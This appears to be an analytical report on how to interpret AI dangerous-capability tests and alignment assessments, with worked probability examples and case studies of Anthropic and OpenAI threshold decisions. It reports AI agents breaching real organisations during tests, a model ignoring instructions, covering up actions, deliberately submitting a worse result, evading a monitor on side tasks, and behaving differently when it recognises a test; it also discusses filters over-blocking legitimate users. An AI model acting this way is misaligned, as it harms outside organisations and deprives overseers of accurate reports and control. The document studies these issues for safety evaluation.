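In 2026, agents under test also broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These incidents show, as no score could, that the skill works on computers nobody had prepared for a test. They don't show how often it would work, since the targets weren't a representative sample. Nor do they show that the models could have caused severe harm once inside.

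#### From a break-in to severe harm

Premise 4 also has to be shown for intrusion. Criminals and governments were breaking into networks long before language models existed, so the premise holds only if models let them do something that a shortage of skill or labour had prevented. Models may do so, because a model can attack far more targets than a human expert can. This effect is much more direct than that of giving a novice better advice about a pathogen.

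Most break-ins cause far less harm than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attacker would probably have to disrupt something like a power grid, or hit a very large number of organisations at once, to cause that much harm. Disrupting a power grid requires knowledge of how the equipment works and how operators would respond, and a network-attack simulation may not test either. Whether an attacker can hit many organisations depends on how quickly those organisations fix the flaws being exploited.

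Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Whether this offsets the help attackers get depends on who has access to the models and how quickly organisations install the fixes, neither of which a test score measures. An expert-level score on intrusion is therefore strong evidence that a model can do the attacker's technical work, but weaker evidence that severe harm would follow.

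### The distance between the test and the harm

An expert-level score is stronger evidence of dangerous capability the closer the task is to the harmful act. Any part of the work that the test leaves out may still stop an attacker. Testers can estimate how close the task is by listing the parts it omits.

| Test | What the testers observe | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answers to written problems | A user who must understand the answers, all laboratory work, materials, production and release |
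| Mythos Preview plan-writing trial | Plans that people write with a model | All laboratory work, materials, production and release |
| Active Site trial | Novices' work with a harmless virus | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, combining the tasks, a dangerous agent, production and release |
| 32-step network attack | Takeover of a simulated network | Active defenders, and turning access into severe harm |
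| ExploitBench | Working attacks on known software flaws | Reaching a target, its other defences, and turning access into severe harm |

The number of missing parts is only a rough guide, because one may be much harder than another. Obtaining materials may stop nearly all novices but hardly anyone who already works in a suitable laboratory, so the list should specify the attacker as well as the harm. A novice with the skills measured by the virology test would still have many obstacles to overcome before causing harm, while a trained virologist who is stuck on one failed experiment may have few left once that problem is solved.

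The distance between a test and the real task matters much less when a model fails, because lacking one essential skill is enough to rule out the dangerous capability. Failure on a long, realistic task can be harder to interpret than failure on a quiz, because the cause may be the model, its user or bad luck in the lab. Active Site needed a second team and more than a year to learn that bad advice had caused many of its failures.

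The distance between the tested skill and serious harm can also shrink while the test stays the same. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three digital tasks relevant to biosecurity, including writing programs for laboratory robots. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. In three laboratory experiments, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the intended DNA. Someone with access to such a robot would need less of the manual skill that many of Active Site's participants lacked, so the same score on a written test would be evidence of greater danger.

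## How far the evidence should raise the estimate of danger, and when to act

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much passing an evaluation should raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous. The rule is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% probability of danger is odds of 1 to 9.

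odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. "Dangerous" here means having the dangerous capability, so a harmless model may still be very skilled.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. These numbers, like the others in the table, are invented.

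| Harmless models that would pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 51% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

If few harmless models would pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous to about 51%. If 60% of harmless models would pass, a pass raises it only to about 15%. A failure still lowers it to about 1.4%, because a harmless model is eight times as likely as a dangerous one to fail (40% against 5%). A failure can therefore be reassuring even when a pass is nearly uninformative. If harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, neither result changes the probability.

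A harmless model can pass if any of the four premises is false. Suppose the 60% of harmless models that pass consist of 15 percentage points that pass through memorised answers, narrow training or exploited scoring, 10 that have a skill that doesn't extend to real work, and 35 that have the real skill but remove no obstacle that matters. Fixing the memorisation and scoring problems would raise the probability that a model that passes is dangerous from 15% to 19%. If the test were also perfectly realistic, the probability would rise to 23%. Raising it further requires evidence about attackers and what stops them, such as an uplift trial.

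The starting probability matters just as much, so two people who agree about the test can still disagree about how likely the model is to be dangerous. With the most informative test in the table, someone who started at 1% should end at about 9%, and someone who started at 30% should end at about 80%.

### Several passes on similar tests

Likelihood ratios from several tests can be multiplied only if passing one test does not make passing the next more likely among harmless models and, separately, among dangerous ones. If a developer's model passed five tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58, multiplying the ratios would raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 52%.

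Five written virology tests don't meet this condition, because a harmless model that knows the literature well will probably pass them all. If every model that passes one test also passes the other four, passing those four adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 15%. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 even between tests of different kinds of work, so tests within one field probably overlap heavily.

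The value of a further test depends on how many harmless models would pass the earlier tests but fail this one. Suppose 30% of the harmless models that passed the written tests would also help novices succeed in a laboratory trial, compared with 80% of the dangerous ones. Success in the trial would then raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 15% to about 32%. Any number of near-identical quizzes would raise it less.

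### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has a different standard of evidence, which doesn't require a starting probability. She holds that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

On the test that 60% of harmless models pass, 95% of dangerous models pass. Because most harmless models pass too, a pass is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. A fail is fairly good evidence that a model is harmless, since only 5% of dangerous models fail, compared with 40% of harmless ones.

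A severe test of danger is a task that a harmless model would almost certainly fail. Such a test can't replace the calculation of odds, because a model can pass it and still be unlikely to be dangerous if danger was very unlikely to begin with. But people who will never agree on a starting probability may still agree on a severe test, and then they can run it.

### Losing a safety argument

When a model passes a rule-out test, its developer can no longer cite the test as a reason to think the model is safe. People often infer from this that the model is dangerous, which is a much stronger claim.

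Suppose an older model failed the test that 60% of harmless models pass, and its successor passed. If each model had an estimated 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, the estimates are now 1.4% for the older model and 15% for its successor. The successor's estimate is about eleven times as high, even though there is hardly any positive evidence that it is dangerous. Passing raised its estimate by only five percentage points, and the other 8.6 points of the gap exist because failing lowered the older model's estimate.

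In 2025, Ho and Berg concluded that biological tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests could show so little either way, and that the danger remained plausible. A developer in this position can't justify lowering its estimate of danger back to 1.4% by pointing out that nobody has proved danger. It needs a harder test that the model fails, or some other evidence of safety.

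### When safeguards are worth their cost

A developer doesn't have to believe that a model is probably dangerous before adding safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous, *H* the harm to expect from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, *r* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. Safeguards reduce the expected loss if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

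*H* already accounts for the chance that nobody misuses the model. If *H* is 1,000, *r* is 80% and *C* is 20 (again, invented numbers), safeguards are worth adding at any probability above 2.5% (20/800).

Before any test, at a 10% probability of danger, the safeguards would prevent 80 units of expected harm for a cost of 20, so the developer should add them by default. A pass raises the probability to 15% and the harm prevented to 120 units, which leaves that decision unchanged. A failure lowers the probability to 1.4% and the harm prevented to 11 units, which is less than the cost. Only a failure could therefore change the decision, so a test that every new model passes can't affect it.

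Someone who thinks serious attempts at biological terrorism are very rare might instead set *H* at 100. The safeguards would then be justified only if the probability of danger were above 25%, so 15% would not be enough. Much of the disagreement about precaution may therefore be about how much harm a dangerous model would do, which no test of the model measures.

The value of *r* depends on whether the safeguards are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to include an attacker, but a developer that relies on a filter needs to check that the filter is on everywhere.

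### What excessive caution costs

Safeguards mostly affect people who mean no harm, because there are so many more of them. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. The filter would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for each malicious request it blocked.

Anthropic accepted this kind of tradeoff when it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. It wrote that it had prioritized its filters' coverage over their precision so that it could launch sooner, and would improve the precision later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic then cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology.

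The filters kept narrowing. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic claims that the safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection. Each block was less disruptive than an outright refusal, because an older Claude model answered instead.

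In computer security, blocking legitimate users can itself increase danger. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws. A defender without access to the model will leave some of those flaws for attackers to find. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop defensive work. The checks also use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

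*C* should include these costs, along with the research lost when scientists give up on a blocked model. They are a good reason to make safeguards narrow and review them often, rather than to wait until danger is more likely than not.

### Anthropic's decisions on weapons

Anthropic acted on a "cannot rule out" standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It activated the protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional" and its explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". On the expected-loss calculation, being unable to rule out the risks was enough to justify the safeguards, provided that their burden was small compared with the harm they might prevent.

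By 2026 this had become the default for known weapons. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, but it classified Mythos 5 as passing it "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The classification is not proof that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1.

The automated tests had little influence on this classification. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one long virology task and 0.77 on another, where Anthropic's mark for notable capability was 0.80. It also missed the lower mark on a test of evading DNA-order screening. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 partly to shorter answers that skipped steps the grading rewarded, and reasonably wasn't reassured by such a small shortfall. But a reader can't tell what score would have changed the classification.

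For novel weapons, the default was the opposite, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2. The strongest evidence that it had included the exercise in which two teams of generalists beat the specialists, and the opinions of experts who had tried to misuse the model.

A third piece of evidence came from a task on a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Models had to predict which of 1,000 unpublished changes to the virus's shell would still let it assemble. When Anthropic supplied training data from a different strain, earlier models' predictions got worse, while Mythos 5's stayed about as good. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. But it had no human scores for comparison, so the result can't show that the model replaces a specialist.

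Anthropic gave more weight to weaknesses that experts had seen. The model rarely produced truly new ideas, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also discounted the high scores because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks. Anthropic could not test any of the designs in a laboratory, so it may have overestimated or underestimated the danger.

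Anthropic still added safeguards aimed at novel weapons. It blocked frontier biology research in Fable 5 and planned to give only vetted users access to those abilities in Mythos 5. These measures protected much more against misuse by customers than against theft, because Anthropic kept its existing security controls and conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

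In November 2026, Anthropic again found that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. Teams using the model had again drawn up plans, and graders rated none above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have met the threshold. Anthropic could answer by naming a feasibility rating that would meet it before testing the next model.

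### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's assessment of Astra makes an unusually clear distinction between deciding to take precautions and finding that a model has a dangerous capability. A model is Critical for computer intrusion if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal.

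On 7 August, after a few days of strong results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out, though it did not claim that Astra had the capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

The later tests were increasingly severe. A model that merely remembered published attacks could get a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it would probably do much worse on 20 recently disclosed flaws and would almost certainly fail the expert-led assessment. OpenAI reports that in that assessment, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, one of the defences that Anthropic's Firefox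 test had left out. Astra also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

These results are very strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. They are somewhat weaker evidence that it meets the exact threshold for Critical, which requires success on "many" systems without human intervention. In its announcement, OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system, and doesn't specify how much the experts directed the model. OpenAI had to extrapolate, but it had good reason to, since a mistaken finding of Critical would mostly have caused delays and frustrated customers.

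The finding changed the safeguards but did not prevent a release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced intrusion skills. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring have to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse.

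### Anthropic's AI research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has been less consistent about AI research. One way to meet its threshold is for AI to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

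thezvi objects that Mythos 5.2 should have counted as well. Anthropic's own estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of its 100 recalculations gave a factor of at least 2. METR had estimated about 1.9, and possibly up to 3, for a later internal model.

The 32 out of 100 recalculations don't amount to a 32% probability, because all 100 share the same method and much of the same data. An acceleration in progress also need not come entirely from AI. But the recalculations come nowhere near ruling out a doubling. Anthropic would have treated Mythos 5.2 as meeting the threshold if it had applied the standard it used for Claude Opus 4. Its policy covers acceleration that the company "observes or expects", so the announcement to investors closed most of this gap within a day.

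### Whether to wait for proof

Critics who want positive evidence of danger have a serious argument. Nobody can prove that a model lacks a capability, so a developer that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" danger could justify any restriction indefinitely. Restrictions are certain to hinder legitimate users, whereas the harm may depend on laboratories and materials that the model can't supply. Peppin and colleagues therefore wanted studies of the whole path to harm, and Ho and Berg quote a sceptic who calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

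Others reply that proof would arrive too late. By the time Active Site published the results of its eight-week trial, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Anthropic told investors that it had identified a significant acceleration in its own progress only after it happened.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this delay mathematically. They take the highest level of danger that a model demonstrates on any test as the estimate of its true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

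1 − exp(−*s* × *d*)

Here *s* is the sensitivity of the tests and *d* is how far the model is above the threshold. Suppose each release adds one unit of danger and *s* is 0.5. Testers have a 39% chance of noticing after one release past the threshold and an 86% chance after four. Doubling the sensitivity would raise the chance after one release to 63%.

The model assumes that no system passes a test for a level it hasn't reached. It therefore accounts for the danger of waiting but not the harm from false alarms, which worries the critics. Bova and colleagues recommend investing in tests both near the current frontier and for more severe dangers, so that a sudden advance can't go unnoticed for long.

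The expected-loss rule partly supports each side. Failing to rule out danger is enough to justify steps that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as monitoring a model or restricting a few kinds of request. A developer should want stronger evidence before keeping a useful model from everyone for years. The developer should also remove a safeguard once new evidence brings *p* low enough, which addresses the complaint that precaution never ends. For example, a large laboratory trial that found little uplift from a current model could justify removing a safeguard against biological weapons. The 2025 trial was too small to justify that, and it tested older models.

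Since September 2026, developers have become more cautious. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that such requirements slow the company's releases and cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. Anthropic postponed the start of training its next generation of models from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as preventive and not a response to any incident.

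OpenAI has also proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is unlikely to be mistaken for skill at one particular test, but it is even less directly related to any specific harm than a virology quiz is. Developers could use it to decide when to look for danger, but not to determine whether the danger exists.

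Under any of these rules, a developer could keep changing its standard of proof after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, what would show their conclusions to be wrong, and whether they fixed those conditions before testing. It also asks for predictions about near-term performance. Developers can also revise the thresholds, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised ones for AI research and novel weapons. A developer that revises a threshold could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both verdicts, so that outsiders can see whether the model or the rule has changed.

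## What stronger capabilities should change in an alignment assessment

A score of 80 on the bicycle test shows that a model can find faults, but not whether it would tell a beginner that unsafe brakes are safe. An *alignment assessment* investigates whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users, and how reliable the findings are. A capability score doesn't directly measure those tendencies, because a more capable model isn't necessarily less honest.

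Capability still matters indirectly, because a more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly, and its abilities can make alignment tests less reliable.

### Attempts, success and severity

The expected harm from a model's own misaligned actions has three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Suppose a company gives an older and a newer model a million tasks each, with invented numbers for everything that follows.

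| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per million tasks | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 25% |
| Harm if it succeeds | 100 | 400 |
| Expected harm per attempt | 5 | 100 |
| Expected harm per million tasks | 50 | 100 |

Over the same number of tasks, the newer model poses twice the total risk of the older one, even though it attempts harm a tenth as often and so looks much better aligned. This is because the expected harm from each attempt is twenty times as high. The company would probably also give the more capable model more work. If it did three million tasks to the older model's one million, the total risk would be six times as high.

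To bring the risk back to 50, the newer model's attempts would have to fall to 0.5 per million tasks, which is hard to verify. If testers watch *n* tasks and see no attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need to watch 300,000 tasks without seeing an attempt to show that a model makes fewer than 10 per million, but six million to show that it makes fewer than 0.5. A developer therefore needs far more evidence of good behaviour from a stronger model to claim the same level of risk.

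### How Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to Mythos Preview. The update covers the risk that the model, while working inside the company, acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as undermining safety research or tampering with future models' training data.

The alignment part of the assessment estimates whether the model would attempt such actions, and the monitoring and security part estimates whether an attempt would succeed despite Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic then considered six routes to harm and rated the protections against each, about half of them as weak and the rest as moderate. Its overall conclusion that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models" depends on several imperfect protections working together.

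Protections work best together when they fail independently, but confidence in both testing and monitoring rested partly on Anthropic's belief that Mythos Preview was poor at acting covertly. If that belief was right, testers would probably have noticed a dangerous tendency, and monitoring would probably catch an attempt to act on it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a dangerous tendency that testers missed, and a 10% chance that its attempts would then succeed. The combined chance is 0.2%. If the model were better at acting covertly than Anthropic thought, both figures might rise, say to 6% and 50%, which would make the combined chance 3%, fifteen times as high.

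### Experience with earlier models

One of Anthropic's reasons for expecting good behaviour is the *continuity argument*. The company had watched its earlier models in heavy use without seeing warning signs, and it believed they could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals for so long. Its training process therefore probably doesn't tend to produce such goals, and a new model trained in a similar way probably lacks them too.

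Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It still counted the argument as some evidence because it judged that the aspects of development most relevant to alignment were similar enough to those of earlier models.

A large gap matters because a lack of warning signs is good evidence only about models that would have shown them. The track record is also short. If a developer had released ten models and none had dangerous goals, its training process could still, at 95% confidence, produce a dangerous model up to about 26% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The case for safety is much stronger if the developer also understands why its training would not produce such goals.

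Experiments on weaker models also counted for less in Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had deliberately trained misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce consistent or subtle misalignment. However, Mythos Preview is much more capable than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic wrote that this significantly limited its confidence that the finding would carry over. A training mistake that leads a weak model to cheat clumsily might cause more serious misbehavior in a stronger one.

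### Relying less on what the model cannot do

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible, relying heavily on the model's limitations. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. In a test where a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task in its written reasoning. Anthropic did not extend its conclusion to the later Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

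By April 2026, Mythos Preview could do many tasks that take a specialist hours or days, though not with complete reliability. Anthropic thought it might be capable of everything the six routes require if it had enough computing power, no monitoring and the freedom to fail and try again. The company therefore stopped relying on limits to the model's ability for reassurance, except for limits on how covertly and reliably it could act.

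Even those limits had weakened. On the side-task test, the model succeeded unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, up from about 0%. At that rate, a developer would almost certainly catch a model that tried repeatedly. This is reassuring about harm that takes many steps or that people can reverse, but less so about an action that needs to succeed only once.

### How the best-aligned model could carry more risk

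Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Similarly, Anthropic used Mythos Preview more widely than earlier models, often with more access and less supervision.

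The main fault Anthropic found was recklessness. When the model was blocked on a task, it occasionally ignored instructions and took excessive measures to finish. In rare cases, earlier versions appeared to cover up what they had done. Anthropic's monitoring found this kind of dishonesty in fewer than two in a million of the model's outputs, which could still mean up to 200 cases in 100 million. Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal behind this behaviour, but thought that an extreme case could leave a lasting security weakness as a side effect.

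The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the mountain comparison because clients can choose not to climb, whereas people affected by AI are more like passengers on an aircraft with AI as its engine. This is a fair point about who has agreed to the risk, but it doesn't change the calculation of its size.

#### What would change the verdict

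The April update has a section titled "Observations that could change our risk assessment", but the section doesn't list any specific ones. Anthropic explains that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the update's conclusions may not hold even for a similar model. It expects to redo the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. Anthropic could make this commitment easier to check by naming triggers in advance, such as a success rate above 10% on the side-task test.

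Anthropic revised the update three days after publishing it. The revision clarifies that its comments about keeping future risk low apply only to failures similar to those found in Mythos Preview, not to every alignment risk that future models might pose. The overall rating stayed the same.

In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The September increase did not follow another large jump in capability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that its newest internal model in August showed no jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

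So a large capability jump had not changed the published rating, but evidence of how models had actually behaved did. This is reasonable if the incidents revealed tendencies that the tests had missed. But the ratings are verbal, so "very low, but higher" could describe a small increase or a tenfold one. In 2025 Anthropic said it understood the routes to harm too poorly to agree on a precise probability.

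In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, including models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and reported minimal effects outside the company.

### When a model recognises a test

Capability can also affect the evidence about a model's tendencies. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

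Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never in tests that it recognises. If it recognises 29% of tests, and recognition is unrelated to their content, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of all tests. If it recognises 95%, they will see it in only 0.1%. Even at 29%, testers could underestimate misbehaviour by much more if the tests the model recognises are the ones in which it would otherwise misbehave.

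Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining Mythos Preview's internal workings found suspicion of being tested that the model had not written down in about 29% of transcripts. In one automated audit in 2025, Opus 4 showed clear written signs of such awareness in about 5% of conversations. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much awareness increased.

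UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. This result is less reassuring because every model AISI tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked, though that doesn't show that the models make the distinction without being asked.

Anthropic responded to the problem mainly by using records of real work inside the company. These records can't mislead in the same way, because the work was not a test, but they contain fewer strange and extreme situations. Anthropic also repeated some of its tests while suppressing the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. In those tests, Mythos Preview became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. This is useful evidence, though Anthropic had no direct proof that suppressing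 these signals would reveal every tendency that depends on the model thinking a situation is real.

#### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test might underperform on purpose. So when scores rise suddenly, older models that scored low may have had the ability without showing it.

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to be faking its unreliability, partly because models had improved gradually. Faking would have required models to move quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and both able and inclined to hide it. A jump in capability weakens this argument because it shows that abilities can change a great deal between two releases.

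The evidence on whether Mythos Preview deliberately underperformed was mixed. Its side-task results fitted a plausible trend across releases, which would be difficult to fake. However, it did worse than Opus 4.6 on two other tests of covert ability, which Anthropic found surprising. In one transcript from a separate AI research test, it submitted a worse result to look less suspicious. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the model could underperform so precisely without visible reasoning about it, but was less confident of this than it had been for previous models.

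Testers can investigate with the same reruns and extra practice they would use to check any jump in scores. If the older model's score quickly approaches the new model's, the old score was too low. This would not prove that the model underperformed on purpose, because poor elicitation has the same effect. In either case, the developer should review any safety conclusion that relied on the old score.

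### Contaminated alignment tests

Contamination undermines an alignment test more than it undermines many capability tests. A model that has memorised the answer to a virology question can still give that answer to someone who wants to misuse it, but memorising the right response to an honesty test may not make the model any more honest elsewhere.

As with capability tests, a developer can also cause this problem by repeatedly adjusting a model until its score improves. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping three sets of data separate:

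- The training data for a fix come from situations unlike the tests.
- A small test recreates the fault, and the developer uses it to compare possible fixes.
- Broader audits and monitoring are *held out*, which means that the developer does not train on them or repeatedly adjust fixes to improve their results.

Suppose a fix reduces a fault from 10% to 1% on the small test, but the fault still appears in 6% of held-out cases. Then most of the apparent improvement was specific to the test. If the developer adjusts the model until the held-out result improves, it will need new held-out cases, because the old ones have become part of development.

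Anthropic used a version of this procedure after employees saw Mythos Preview behave recklessly during early internal use. It added training tasks that penalised such behaviour but did not copy the settings where employees had seen it. Any later improvement in those settings would therefore have to come from a more general change in the model.

The separation was imperfect because audit findings still influenced training decisions. A technical error also gave the scoring software access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Those rewards might have shaped what the model wrote in its reasoning, which testers use as evidence of its intentions. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models might not reveal the error's effects.

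Published safety research can also contaminate training data. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because they had trained on transcripts from Anthropic's research into deception. Anthropic added measures that largely removed the behaviour, but thezvi lists repeated training on such transcripts among the problems covered in the August 2026 risk report. Contamination can therefore worsen a model's behaviour as well as inflate its test results.

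### What agent-safety benchmarks measure

Outsiders often compare models by their scores on public safety benchmarks, but those scores may just measure capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Only 18 models completed all three of the benchmarks with broad coverage.

These three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. This isn't necessarily a fault, since one tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour, another whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in its data, and AgentHarm whether it carries out harmful tasks. But a good score on one can't substitute for good scores on the others.

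AgentHarm also shows how capability can distort a safety score, because it counts a failed harmful attempt as safe. Suppose one model attempts every harmful task but completes only 20% of the work, while its successor attempts half of them and completes 90% of the work on those. The successor's safety score is 0.55, compared with 0.80 for the first model, even though it attempts fewer harmful tasks. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score but the second-lowest score of the 18 models on a test of graduate-level science. Its AgentHarm score alone can't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or was too weak to complete them.

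Wang and colleagues compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour. More knowledgeable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60 across 20 models). They did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models), but this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40. The change is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.78.

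Small samples can easily produce false patterns. Scores on two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among all 18. Each model also had only one run per benchmark. The audit therefore gives no good basis for predicting a new model's alignment from its capability, in either direction.

### Whether a large jump requires a fresh assessment

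Anthropic still uses the continuity argument. In its August risk report, it claims that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely, but it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The company's policy also requires it to publish a new discussion of risk when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic did this too late, because outside partners appear to have had access to Mythos Preview well before the update came out on 7 April. A new assessment can affect who gets access only if it is done before access is given.

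Even a prompt assessment might miss misalignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that neither capability tests nor auditing exercises strongly support Anthropic's belief that its assessment would have caught a misaligned Mythos Preview. In an auditing exercise, investigators try to find the fault in a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic had run four of these exercises, using models weaker than Mythos Preview. In the most recent one, the audit missed the model, which misbehaved only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce, although monitoring did catch the behaviour.

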